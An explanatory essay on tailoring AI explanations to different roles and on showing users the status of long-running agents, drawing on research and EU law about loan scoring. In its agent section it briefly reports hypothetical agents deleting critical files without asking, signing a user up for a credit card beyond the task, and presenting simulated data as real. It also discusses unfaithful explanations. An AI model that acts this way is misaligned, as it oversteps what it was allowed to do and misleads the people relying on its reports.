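# Explaining AI Decisions to Different Audiences and Showing Users What a Long-Running AI System Is Doing

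## What users need to know about an AI system's reasoning and status

People who use an AI system often need to know why it produced its output and, when the work takes a while, how the work is going. For decades, researchers have studied how to explain outputs, mostly for systems that made one decision at a time, such as scoring a loan application. Showing progress used to be left to interface designers, who used features such as progress bars. Users now need both explanations and progress reports from an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without an instruction for each step.

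Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks an agent to research paper bag suppliers and place an order for under $400. The agent opens a dozen shop pages, finds that the cheapest shop cannot ship until next month, and picks another. When the owner checks the screen fifteen minutes later, it shows a spinning icon next to the name of a supplier that charges $60 more than one the owner already knew. The owner can't tell why the agent chose this supplier or what it is doing now. It might still be comparing prices, waiting for a card number, or stuck on a login page, or it might have already paid. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example, in which an agent buying business supplies on a budget runs into out-of-stock items and slow shipping while the user may or may not be watching.

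The answers to the owner's two questions stay useful for different lengths of time. The status "comparing prices" is useful only until the order goes out, while the owner can still step in. The reason for choosing the supplier can still be useful months later, for instance if the bags turn out too thin or an accountant asks about the extra $60.

Answers about status and answers about reasoning also rest on different evidence. Every tool call a model makes passes through software that engineers call the harness. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, defines it as the software that provides the control loop, executes the tools and manages the turns. The owner can therefore check a log of those calls to see whether an order has gone out, but the log has no entry for why. That explanation has to come from text the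 model wrote while working or from something written afterwards, and the owner cannot tell whether either is accurate just by reading it. Status should therefore be easier to report correctly than reasoning, at least when the designer takes it from the log instead of having the model describe its own progress.

### The terms

Terms in this field overlap in meaning, and people use them loosely. The table defines nine of them, each with an example from the bakery.

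| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A person's position towards a system: affected person, operator, overseer, auditor or developer | The owner is the operator, and a supplier who loses the order is an affected person. |
| Agent | An AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, without an instruction for each step | From one request, the program searches shops, compares prices and fills in the order form. |
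| Run | One stretch of an agent's work, from the user's request to its end | The run starts with the owner's message and ends when the order number appears. |
| Reasoning trace | The text a model generates before its answer, also called its chain of thought | "Shop B needs five weeks, too late, try shop C" stands somewhere in four pages of the same. |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened, rewritten version of the reasoning trace, made for the user | "Ruled out two shops because of delivery times." |
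| Post-hoc explanation | An account of a decision produced after the decision was made | The next day the owner asks "why shop C?" and the model writes a paragraph in reply. |
| Faithfulness | How far an explanation reflects what actually produced the decision, as opposed to how convincing it sounds | The paragraph cites delivery times, and it is unfaithful if the agent really took the first shop with a working checkout. |
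| Appropriate reliance | Accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | The owner approves shop C if it meets the budget and the deadline, and cancels if it doesn't. |
| Task state | The condition a run is in, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed | The run is "waiting for input" because the order form needs a card number. |

"Agent" is the most contested of these terms. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* instead emphasizes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes an action, observes the outcome, and repeats. The loop is more useful for deciding what users need to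 see, because the plan can change on each pass, as it did when the cheapest shop turned out to be slow. The owner learns of the change only if somebody has designed a way to show it.

The same glossary lists two uses for the reasoning trace: it improves the model's performance on the task, and it gives people or automated monitors something to review. These uses are somewhat in tension, because text that helps a model complete a task may not be text a bakery owner can read. It is also disputed whether the trace faithfully reflects the model's reasoning.

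### Explanation, description and status

A general description of how the system works is a third kind of account, which people mistake for both of the others. Its standard form is the model card, a document that sets out how developers trained a model, what they intend it for and how well it did in tests. A model card covers questions that people have before they delegate a task. Model cards are also long, and Bansal and colleagues note that the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, runs to more than 60 pages.

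A general description of an AI system can be true and still mislead users about a particular run. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart features from a public dataset about leaves, and it returned a chart of simulated data. Anyone who knew that ChatGPT could browse the web would have expected it to fetch the real dataset, but the part of the system that wrote and ran the plotting code had no internet access. A user about to paste the chart into a report needed to know that the numbers were made up.

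Users also can't reliably generalise from one run to the system's usual behaviour. Bansal and colleagues imagine an agent that proves the same theorem twice but checks its proof with a theorem prover only once. Even a good explanation of the checked proof would give the user the wrong idea of what the agent usually does.

Status and explanation are most easily confused at the end of a run. "Completed" is a task state that means the agent has stopped and marked the work as done. The user still has to judge whether the result meets their goal, which can take considerable effort. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that delivers a 100-page literature survey. To judge its quality, the user has to find out which sources the agent searched, whether the references exist and which papers are missing. A green tick next to "completed" encourages the user to skip these checks.

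### Explanations that satisfy and explanations that help

If the bakery's agent picks a suitable supplier in 80 runs out of 100, an owner who approves everything gets 80 good orders and 20 bad ones. If the agent adds a fluent paragraph praising each choice, and the owner enjoys the paragraphs but still approves everything, there are still 20 bad orders. If each order instead shows the delivery date and the full price including shipping, the owner can catch any of the 20 that would arrive late or exceed the budget, though these bare facts might well score lower than the paragraphs in a satisfaction survey.

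An explanation helps people decide if it widens the gap between how often they accept right outputs and how often they accept wrong ones, so this gap is the thing to measure. If an explanation raises both rates by the same amount, it has only made people more likely to accept any output. A designer who asks users "was this explanation helpful?" will have trouble telling these two effects apart.

Visible reasoning may please people without helping them. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people wait for agents, cites earlier work on the labor illusion, in which visible signs of computation can raise people's opinion of a result whatever its actual quality. It also cites Fernandes and colleagues, who found that verbose reasoning traces can impair users' performance and leave them poor judges of how well they did. Together, these findings suggest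 that a designer shouldn't take users' contentment with a scrolling trace as evidence that they follow it, though neither finding shows that traces are useless. One person interviewed for the study, who had no technical background, could not evaluate what the agent was doing and settled for "I basically trust it." Such trust doesn't vary with whether the agent is right, so it doesn't meet the definition of appropriate reliance.

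### What each side has to convey

The information discussed so far goes from agent to user, which Bansal and colleagues treat as half of a two-way exchange. They borrow the idea of common ground from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan, who used it to mean the knowledge and assumptions that two people in a conversation share. To reach common ground, each party needs evidence that the other has understood a message as intended. Bansal and colleagues use the term in a practical sense and don't claim that agents understand as people do.

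They identify twelve challenges, five of which concern what the agent must convey to the user. Before a run, the user needs to know what the agent can do and what it is about to do; during the run, what it is doing; and afterwards, whether it reached the goal and what else it changed. Designers easily forget these other changes. In one example, an agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. The bakery's agent might likewise have opened a trade account or agreed to a monthly delivery. The user would not learn this from a correct status ("completed") or a faithful explanation of why the agent chose the supplier.

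Three more challenges involve what the user must tell the agent: the goal, the preferences that limit how the agent may reach it, and what it should do differently next time. One user in the paper asks for a business trip and gets an itinerary better suited to a holiday, with scenic multi-stop flights and a resort far from the meeting. Our baker asked for paper bags under $400 but never mentioned that they must be safe for food. A timely explanation can show the user that a requirement is missing, though it can't supply the requirement. Pu and colleagues built a side chat called Sidecar that reads an agent's run as it happens and lists the decisions the agent made without asking. Sixteen people worked on tasks with and without it. Sidecar helped them notice choices they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished product. They also reported a higher mental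 workload with Sidecar, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to what the agent was doing.

The remaining four challenges apply in both directions, and two of them conflict. Users must be able to verify what the agent does, but the agent must not overwhelm them with detail. Bansal and colleagues give an example of each failure. In the first, an agent that manages server storage deletes old files without asking, including critical project documents. In the second, an agent that runs a user's social media accounts sends dozens of notices about drafts, analytics and small schedule changes, and the user overlooks the important one, about a post the agent has rescheduled to the same time as a sensitive industry event.

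Bansal and colleagues based their list of problems on their own experience building agents and on the earlier literature. Most of their examples are invented, and they don't claim that the list is exhaustive or say how often each problem occurs. Anthropic has some indirect evidence on frequency from Claude Code, its coding agent. In a sample of 500,000 cases where people interrupted the agent, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, which is the user-to-agent direction. Another 17% were because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the reasons, and some of those runs were no doubt really stuck, but a clear status display might have prevented some of the interruptions in this second group.

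### Why the problem grew

According to older guidance consolidated by the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, people lose their flow after waiting about one second, and their attention wanders after about ten. Chatbots that replied within seconds roughly fit these limits, but agents take longer.

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median turn in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted by the user, so one run can contain several turns. The length of the longest turns changed much more than the median. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic guesses that the drop came from a wave of new users and a return to ordinary office work after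 the holidays. Most delegated work is still short, so a design meant only for overnight runs would suit a small minority of it.

Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which Claude Code agents built eleven features for an iPhone app, one after another, over 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time. The rest went to tool calls, such as builds and test suites, and to idle stretches in which an agent had ended its turn and was waiting for a message. These figures cover one developer's night, and the agent that classified each second estimated that it had misclassified about 10% of them. Still, a user who checked at a random moment would usually have found the model inactive, and a label that only read "working" would not have shown whether a test suite was running or an agent was idle.

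Users also can't assume that an agent will work for as long as they ask. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is a benchmark of 222 tasks in which agents are told how long to work, from about a minute to several days. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code, typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9, so a request for one hour might produce a run of about 20 minutes or nearly three hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, missed by a factor of only 1.2, so such large errors aren't inherent to agents. These figures measure how well agents follow a time limit, not how well they forecast the time a task will take, but an agent that can't keep to an hour is probably also unreliable at estimating whether an hour of work remains.

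Developers have trained models to write at length before they answer or act, so users often have a lot of text to look at while they wait. Pu and colleagues interviewed twelve people at a large technology company about their most recent waits. Almost all of them use agents several times a day, yet they could not predict how long a wait would last; one put the range at anything from five seconds to an hour. Ten of the twelve said they often watched the agent to catch mistakes. This sometimes helped, as when one of them saw the agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it, but they mostly found the traces illegible. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven mentioned their phones or social media, which tended to hold them longer than they had intended. One participant who kept watching still missed the moment the run finished, and said this happened "all the time."

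## Working out which explanation each role needs

Only the bakery owner had to understand what the agent did, but many AI systems have a larger audience. Suppose a bank turns down a loan application because its scoring model gave the applicant 612 points and the bank lends only at 640 or above. A high debt ratio lowered the score by 22 points, a short credit history lowered it by 15, and on-time payments raised it by 9. The applicant wants to know how to get a loan. The loan officer has to decide whether to overrule the score. An auditor has to judge whether the bank treats applicants fairly, and a developer may suspect a bug. Sending all four the same list of points will help the loan officer a little and the others hardly at all.

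A designer can work out what each person needs in five steps:

1. List the people who build, use, check or live with the system's decisions.
2. Name the decision each of them has to make.
3. Find out what each of them already knows.
4. Collect the questions they ask.
5. Match an explanation to each question.

Teams that start at the fifth step, with whatever explanation their software can already produce, usually end up with explanations that make most sense to the people who build the models (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021, *Beyond Expertise and Roles*).

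### Who the people are and what they decide

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett et al., 2018) sorts people into six roles by their relationship to a machine learning system. Creators own or build the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors use those outputs to make decisions. Decision-subjects are affected by those decisions, data-subjects are the people whose personal data trained the model, and examiners audit or investigate the system.

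One of their scenarios, a loan application, includes people a bank might overlook when listing who needs an explanation. Past borrowers never see the model, but it learned from their records, and some may want to know what would happen if they asked the bank to delete those records. Deletion would immediately change a model that looks up similar past cases, but a neural network would stay the same until someone retrained it.

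In the same scenario, Tomsett and colleagues class the employee who talks to the applicant as an operator, because that employee only passes the decision on, and the senior staff who set the lending rules as executors. A loan officer who can overrule the score needs grounds for doing so, while one who can't mostly needs an explanation they can repeat to a disappointed customer. It isn't always obvious who makes the decision. In a medical scenario, Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor was the doctor, who recommends a treatment, or the patient, who accepts or declines it.

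Naming the decision matters because the decision determines which facts are worth explaining. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user researchers at IBM, one of whom worked on software that predicts late deliveries. Its users wanted the reason for a predicted delay because their next action depended on it. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. Even an accurate list of the model's most influential inputs might not help them decide whether to call.

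Some people on the list may want no explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, and only about half expressed interest in explanations. Some relied on developers they trusted, and others preferred to experiment with the system themselves. Yet 11 of the 18 said that they or others sometimes needed to examine the technical details, so it helps to ask people when they want an explanation as well as whether they want one. The interviewees were mid-career and senior professionals with postgraduate degrees, and a refused applicant, who can't call the developer, may feel differently.

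### What each person already knows

People in the same role can know very different things. Suresh and colleagues point out that the "consumer" of a diagnostic model could be a doctor or a patient. They describe a person by three types of knowledge: formal (theory learned through study), instrumental (practice with tools) and personal (lived experience). Each type can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting, giving nine combinations.

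The grid accounts for the loan applicant's personal knowledge, whereas a simple scale from novice to expert would put the applicant at the bottom. The applicant knows things that nobody at the bank does, such as that the car loan in the credit report is already paid off. An applicant who is shown the inputs can therefore catch errors that a statistician given the same explanation would not.

A small study of job recommendations gives another reason to separate these types of knowledge. Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2023), in *A Co-design Study for Multi-stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations*, showed three kinds of explanation to two job candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives. The candidates wanted short texts that made facts such as salary and travel distance easy to find. The recruiters also preferred text but disagreed about its length, as a longer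 text would give them more to discuss when persuading both sides. The company representatives preferred a graph of the connections between candidate and vacancy.

Schellingerhout and colleagues had expected people who knew about AI to prefer the graph, but a candidate with a lot of AI knowledge preferred text, and the company representatives liked the graph despite lacking a strong background in AI. The researchers attribute this to experience with reading graphs, a form of instrumental knowledge that asking about AI expertise would not reveal. The study had two people per group, which is too few to establish what recruiters in general want, especially when those two disagree.

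Asking people to rate their own knowledge is quick but unreliable. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) randomly split 410 human resources managers in Germany into three groups. The managers rated their AI literacy and then judged five factual statements about a dashboard that ranked job applicants. In every group, those with the highest self-ratings got fewer statements right on average than those with the lowest: 1.98 against 2.70, 2.29 against 2.93, and 2.48 against 2.73. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends recording people's knowledge of the domain, AI and data analysis separately, and suggests firmer evidence for domain knowledge, such as years of experience or certifications.

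### Four ways to divide an audience

A designer can categorize people by role or type of knowledge without talking to them. Hoffman and colleagues instead used interviews to build the Stakeholder Playbook, a table of what different groups want explained. All but two of their participants had experience in more than one role. People in different roles can also share needs. For example, legal and contracting professionals might need similar explanations, and both end users and policy analysts might need to understand edge cases, where the system is near the limits of what it can handle.

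The interviews also revealed needs that a designer choosing among explanation techniques would miss. Participants wanted to be able to contact a trusted engineer, see how the system fails and misleads, and know what data had gone into it. Several had to explain the system to someone else, such as a commander, so they needed to understand it well enough to answer questions. The Playbook therefore lists explanations along with the people each group needs access to and cautions for whoever does the explaining.

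The engineering standard IEEE 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. A buyer can write a level into a contract and have somebody test whether the system meets it. The levels describe what information the system provides, so meeting one doesn't guarantee that anyone understands that information.

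| Way of dividing people | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| By role (Tomsett and colleagues) | People who never touch the system, such as past borrowers | Differences in knowledge within a role |
| By knowledge and context (Suresh and colleagues) | Expertise that a job title hides, including lived experience | Who has the authority to change a decision |
| By interviews with role-holders (Hoffman and colleagues) | Needs shared across roles, and the wish to talk to a person | The needs of anyone the researchers didn't interview |
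| By levels of transparency per group (IEEE 7001-2021) | Whether a system meets a stated target | Whether readers understand what they get |

These approaches are compatible. A team can use roles to draw up the list, split a role where its members know different things, correct the result through interviews, and set levels once it knows what to provide. Tomsett and colleagues and Hoffman and colleagues both allow for people who hold several roles, but these people are easy to overlook in a table with one row per role. A loan officer who also trains new staff, for example, has the needs listed in two rows. Listing decisions instead of people avoids the problem, because deciding whether to overrule a score and teaching someone when to overrule one each get an explanation, whoever reads it.

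### Collecting the questions

Liao and colleagues treat an explanation as an answer to a question, so they list users' needs as questions. To build their question bank, they identified the question that each explanation technique available at the time answers, then added questions about the system's data, output and performance. The questions fall into nine categories. Five cover most of what people ask about a single decision: why the system produced this output, why it didn't produce another, what would happen if an input changed, how to get a different outcome, and how reliable the output is. The other four cover how the system works overall, what data it learned from, what its output means, and which changes would leave the outcome the same.

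They then tested the bank in interviews with designers. Each designer first listed, unprompted, the questions users ask about their product, then went through cards showing the bank's categories. The interviews yielded 170 questions, of which 124 fitted the categories. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as too specific to one product and used 24 to extend the bank. So the original categories covered about 84% of the questions that could apply to AI products in general. However, the questions came from designers who knew the users, not from the users themselves.

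A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), turned the bank into a procedure. Designers ask users what they would need to know about the system, why they ask, and what sort of answer they expect. They group similar questions and rank the groups, for instance by how often each came up. They then work with engineers to find a technique for each high-priority group, build a design, and check it against what users originally asked for. One team followed this procedure with nine doctors and research nurses while building a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as unplanned hospital admissions. When a team can't reach users, it can use the bank as a checklist, but must then guess their priorities.

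The bank dates from 2020 and suits models that score or classify. In *Understanding Stakeholders’ Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people at ten organisations to find out what they want to know about large language models. The interviewees included legal teams, product managers and customer service staff as well as developers and end users. These people depend on one another across companies. For example, one firm's researcher picks another firm's model, the researcher's legal team has to ask how that firm collected its data, and a customer's quality team has to check the finished product's outputs.

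| What people wanted to know | Share who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Design decisions behind the model | 53% |
| The system's rationale for an output | 47% |
| A basic explanation of language models | 24% |
| The model's limits | 22% |
| How it handles customer data | 20% |
| Whether a model generated the output | 18% |
| How confident the model is in each output | 2% |

Developers, researchers and quality assessors mostly wanted technical details that would help them choose a model, debug a system or spot possible harms. Designers and product managers were more concerned with what to tell customers. The quality assessors also wanted to know who the customers and end users were so they could test for social biases, but they had no way to find out from their position in the chain.

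Confidence values may still matter, despite the last row. Balayn and colleagues found that nobody mentioned many of the items that earlier research had identified, and that some of the people deploying these systems didn't know what harms to ask about. Participants also used "explainability", "transparency" and "accountability" loosely, and distinguished between them only when prompted. The researchers advise leaving such words out of some studies and asking people about their work instead. Developers, for instance, mentioned data access rights when discussing training and evaluation, but not when discussing explainability.

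I would be wary, then, of either method alone.

In an open interview, people don't raise the questions they don't know to ask, and with a checklist, they are tempted to say yes to everything. Asking open questions before showing the cards, as Liao and colleagues did, guards against both problems.

### Matching an explanation to each question

Most explanations of a single decision rely on two techniques. One, *feature attribution*, gives each input a number for how far it moved the output up or down from a reference point. For the refused loan, the reference is an applicant who scores 640, and the sum is 640 − 22 − 15 + 9 = 612. If the bank had used its average applicant as the reference, the contributions would probably be different, but the score would still be 612. In a complicated model, an input's effect also depends on the other inputs. SHAP, a popular method, deals with this by averaging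 the input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added.

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different outcome. Someone has to decide what counts as small and which inputs may change, because telling loan applicants they would have been approved if they were older doesn't help them.

Suppose the bank's model is a simple scorecard that subtracts 2 points for each percentage point of debt ratio (the share of income that goes to debt payments) and adds 1 point for each month of credit history. The applicant has a debt ratio of 46% and 25 months of history, while the reference applicant has 35% and 40 months.

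| Question | Technique | Answer for the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Why this score? | Feature attribution | Debt ratio −22, short history −15, on-time payments +9 |
| Why not approved? | Counterfactual, or a similar applicant who succeeded | The same applicant with a debt ratio of 32% would score 640 |
| What if one input changed? | Running the model again with the new value, or plotting the score against that input | At a debt ratio of 40%, the score would be 624 |
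| How can the outcome change? | Counterfactual limited to things the person can change | Cut the debt ratio to 32%, or cut it to 38% and wait a year |
| How sure is the model? | Accuracy figures, or an estimate of uncertainty for this case | How often past borrowers with similar scores defaulted |

People readily treat an explanation that answers one question as if it answered another. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with an invented application for a higher credit card limit. Four of the nine people interviewed thought a feature's negative contribution showed which way to change its value. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, so their values must be low and the applicant should raise them. For a debt ratio, that advice would hurt the applicant's chances. Seven of the nine made the opposite mistake with counterfactuals,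 which show the smallest change that would alter the decision. They assumed that the features in that change had mattered most to the original score.

Showing people all the explanations together didn't reliably help, because they tended to settle on one they liked and read the others as confirming it. A chatbot that answered each question with the right kind of explanation didn't reliably help either. The interface in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) offers a menu of questions about a loan decision and links them to suitable techniques, so it might have the same problem.

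Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells users when the explanation on screen can't answer their question, says why, and supplies one that can. They tested it with 316 people, who later answered questions without the chatbot's help. Some of the questions couldn't be answered from the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who had seen only a feature attribution with a short note recognised 28.7% of these questions, compared with 49.7% for people whose chatbot only pointed out the limits and 65.7% for people who had used the full version.

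Both chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the others, so practice may explain part of their advantage. It doesn't easily explain the gap between the two chatbots, because their users took almost the same time. The participants also did better on questions that the explanation did answer, so they hadn't simply learned to answer "cannot tell". Based on these results, a letter to a loan applicant should give the reasons for the decision separately from what the applicant can do next, and say that the reasons are not a list of things to change.

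### One refusal, four explanations

The following texts are for the same refused loan, and all figures beyond the score, the cutoff and the three contributions are invented. The applicant has to decide whether to correct an error, change something and reapply, or go elsewhere:

> We could not offer you a loan because your score was 612 and we need 640. Your debt payments, which take up 46% of your income, and your 25-month credit history lowered your score. Paying your bills on time raised it. If your debt payments fell to 32% of your income and nothing else changed, you would score 640. If any of these figures is wrong, you can send us proof and we will score you again.

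The law may require the bank to include more than this. The loan officer can overrule the score, and needs to know how much weight it can bear:

> The applicant scored 612, below the cutoff of 640. A debt ratio of 46% lowered the score by 22 points and a 25-month credit history lowered it by 15, while on-time payments raised it by 9. Under last year's lower cutoff, 9% of borrowers scoring 600 to 620 defaulted, compared with 6% of those scoring 640 to 660. The debt figures come from a credit report dated 3 May. A reviewer can overrule the result if newer documents show lower debts, and should record why.

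The auditor has to decide whether the bank's lending needs correcting, which no single case can settle:

> From January to June, the bank used Scorecard 4.2 to assess 10,000 applications and refused 3,100 of them. It refused 38% of applicants under 30 and 29% of older applicants. Short credit history accounts for most of the difference. Officers overruled 140 refusals and recorded their reasons. In a sample of 200 refusal letters, 196 named the factors that had lowered the applicant's score the most.

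The developer has to decide whether to change the model or the code around it:

> Scorecard 4.2 scored application 58213 using a debt_ratio of 0.46 and a history_months of 25. The reference values are 0.35 and 40, with a score of 640. Recalculating the application's score from the stored inputs gives the same result. Separately, history_months is missing in 6% of applications this month, up from 2%, and the import script replaces missing values with 0.

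With only the applicant's letter, the loan officer would have no default rate or date for the credit report, and so no basis for overruling the score. The auditor would learn nothing from the letter about other applicants, and the developer couldn't use it to reproduce the score.

The officer's note could easily mislead the applicant, even though it is short and contains the reasons. The applicant might read "−22" as the number of points to win back, but regaining them would bring the score only to 634. The default rates might also come across as an accusation. The auditor would need thousands of such notes, and the developer would still need the model version.

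The auditor's report doesn't mention this applicant. A loan officer who read it might start approving younger applicants to even out the rates, but whether to do that is a policy question for the bank. The developer could learn from the report that credit history drives the difference in refusals, but not whether a fault in the code also contributes.

The developer's record is the most complete account of the score, but it is the least useful one for anyone else. The import fault it describes matters a great deal to applicants with missing histories, who look as if they have no credit history, but this applicant's history wasn't missing. Publishing such records could also help people game the system, and Tomsett and colleagues note that a lender may worry about applicants who understand it too well. That concern is stronger for inputs that people can fake than for debts they have really paid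 off.

### Where tailoring has failed to help

Four explanations take more work than one, and there is little evidence that the extra work helps. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose participants had different levels of experience, but only five analysed whether the difference mattered. Their results conflict. In one, the most experienced people gained more from the explanations and the least experienced did worse with them, while another found no significant difference between groups.

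Giving each role the format it prefers doesn't ensure that people use the explanations. After the job-recommendation interviews, Schellingerhout tested the formats on 30 people, ten from each role (*Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, 2024). Each person picked the best match from a list twice, once with real explanations and once with random ones. They rated the system about the same both times, and chose correctly slightly less often with the real explanations. Schellingerhout concludes that people applied their own reasoning and paid little attention to the explanations. The drop in correct choices may not mean much, because participants were working with someone else's CV or vacancy and recruiters often produce the "correct" answers in this field by hand. Those reasons don't account as easily for the similar ratings.

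Kalff and Simbeck's experiment shows how much the effect of an explanation can vary within a single role. After the plain dashboard, each manager saw a version with one of three additions: the features that mattered most, counterfactuals, or a description of the model's ranking criteria. All three raised average ratings, but only the feature list significantly improved understanding, and only among managers with high self-rated literacy, whose correct answers rose from 1.98 to 3.35 out of five. That group had started unusually low, which Kalff and Simbeck attribute to chance or some bias in the sample, so the true gain may be smaller. The ranking criteria lowered the number of correct answers at every literacy level, for example from 2.68 to 2.20 in the middle group, and counterfactuals lowered it from 2.93 to 2.36 among managers with low literacy.

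Tiredness might explain some of the decline, since everyone saw the plain dashboard first. But the managers who got the feature list also saw it after the plain dashboard, and they showed no significant decline. The result doesn't necessarily count against using counterfactuals in the applicant's letter. The managers had to say what a dashboard showed, whereas a refused applicant wants to know what to change, which a counterfactual shows.

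Language models make it easy to write a version of an explanation for every reader, but the versions may not suit their intended readers. In *ELI-Why* (2025), people read explanations that GPT-4 had written for particular levels of education, and matched them to the intended level only about half the time. GPT-4 is now an old model. In the more recent *Mind the Prompt* (2026), raters matched explanations of task plans to the intended reader in 49.8% of cases for a construction project and 62.4% for a farming one. These rates are better than chance, but raters recognised only 36.7% of the construction explanations written for non-experts.

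Rewriting can also introduce errors. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a language model may distort an accurate explanation by leaving things out or inventing causes. Readers may not notice, so asking for their impressions may not reveal the problem. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compares explanation charts with and without generated text on how well people feel they understand the system and how much they trust its decisions. Neither measure would show whether the text was accurate. This risk is a reason for the bank to have code fill in the numbers in each letter and to check any generated wording against them.

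Tailoring to the individual has had better results. *ReLay* (2026) reports that people understood research summaries better when a language model wrote them around the reader's own questions than when an expert wrote a fixed version. The two versions also differed in length, style and interactivity, so personalisation may not be what helped. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of personalisation by comparing ways of ordering the explanation of a recommendation. People answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed their own history, against 63.9% to 73.0% with three other orderings. A bank has no such history for a first-time applicant, so it would have to start with the role and the questions people in that role usually ask.

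## Meeting the legal duties to explain

The law governs what a bank must tell an applicant when it refuses a loan. In the European Union, two laws give the applicant a right to an explanation: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act, whose rules take effect in stages. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Other duties are meant to inform the organisation that uses an AI system, the staff who oversee it and the regulators who check it. Several of these don't apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed most duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that score borrowers or screen job candidates.

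### The person affected: data protection law

When a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and for the likely consequences. The leading case on what this means is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A phone operator refused to give a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency's explanation was not enough, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency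 had already met its duty.

CK sued again, and the next court asked an expert what the agency should give her. The expert said this included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

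The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her personal data the agency had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this standard. The Court reasoned that the right to an explanation exists so that people can contest an automated decision or give their own view of it, which they can't do unless they understand the reasons for it. The agency also couldn't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse.

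A simple formula may be easier to explain. The bank's scorecard subtracts 2 points for each percentage point of debt ratio, and the bank can explain that in one sentence of a letter.

The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. If a bank has a language model write plausible reasons for a refusal, but the score rested on something else, the letter fails that requirement, however clear it is. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the result that led to CK being refused, including why that result differed from the one it had sent her.

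The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual, like the line in the bank's letter about cutting debt payments to 32% of income. A bank would be unwise to send only that. As Xuan and colleagues found, readers can mistake it for a list of what mattered most, and it also leaves out any data that it doesn't change. An EU bank could add something like this to the letter:

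> We calculated your score automatically from your income, your debt payments, the length of your credit history and your record of paying bills. The last three come from a credit report dated 3 May. We compared each figure with that of an applicant who would only just get a loan. You can ask a member of staff to review the decision and tell them why you disagree.

The last sentence reflects Article 22(3), which in most such cases gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. These rules may still apply to a bank if a loan officer signs off on the score. In *SCHUFA*, a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

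Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied access to data when access would reveal one. The Court rejected such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person gets to see.

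### The person affected: the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that the GDPR right can miss, because it also applies when a person makes the decision based on a system's output. For example, if a recruiter rejects a candidate after reading an automated ranking, the candidate can ask the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, for "clear and meaningful explanations". According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, these must cover the role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

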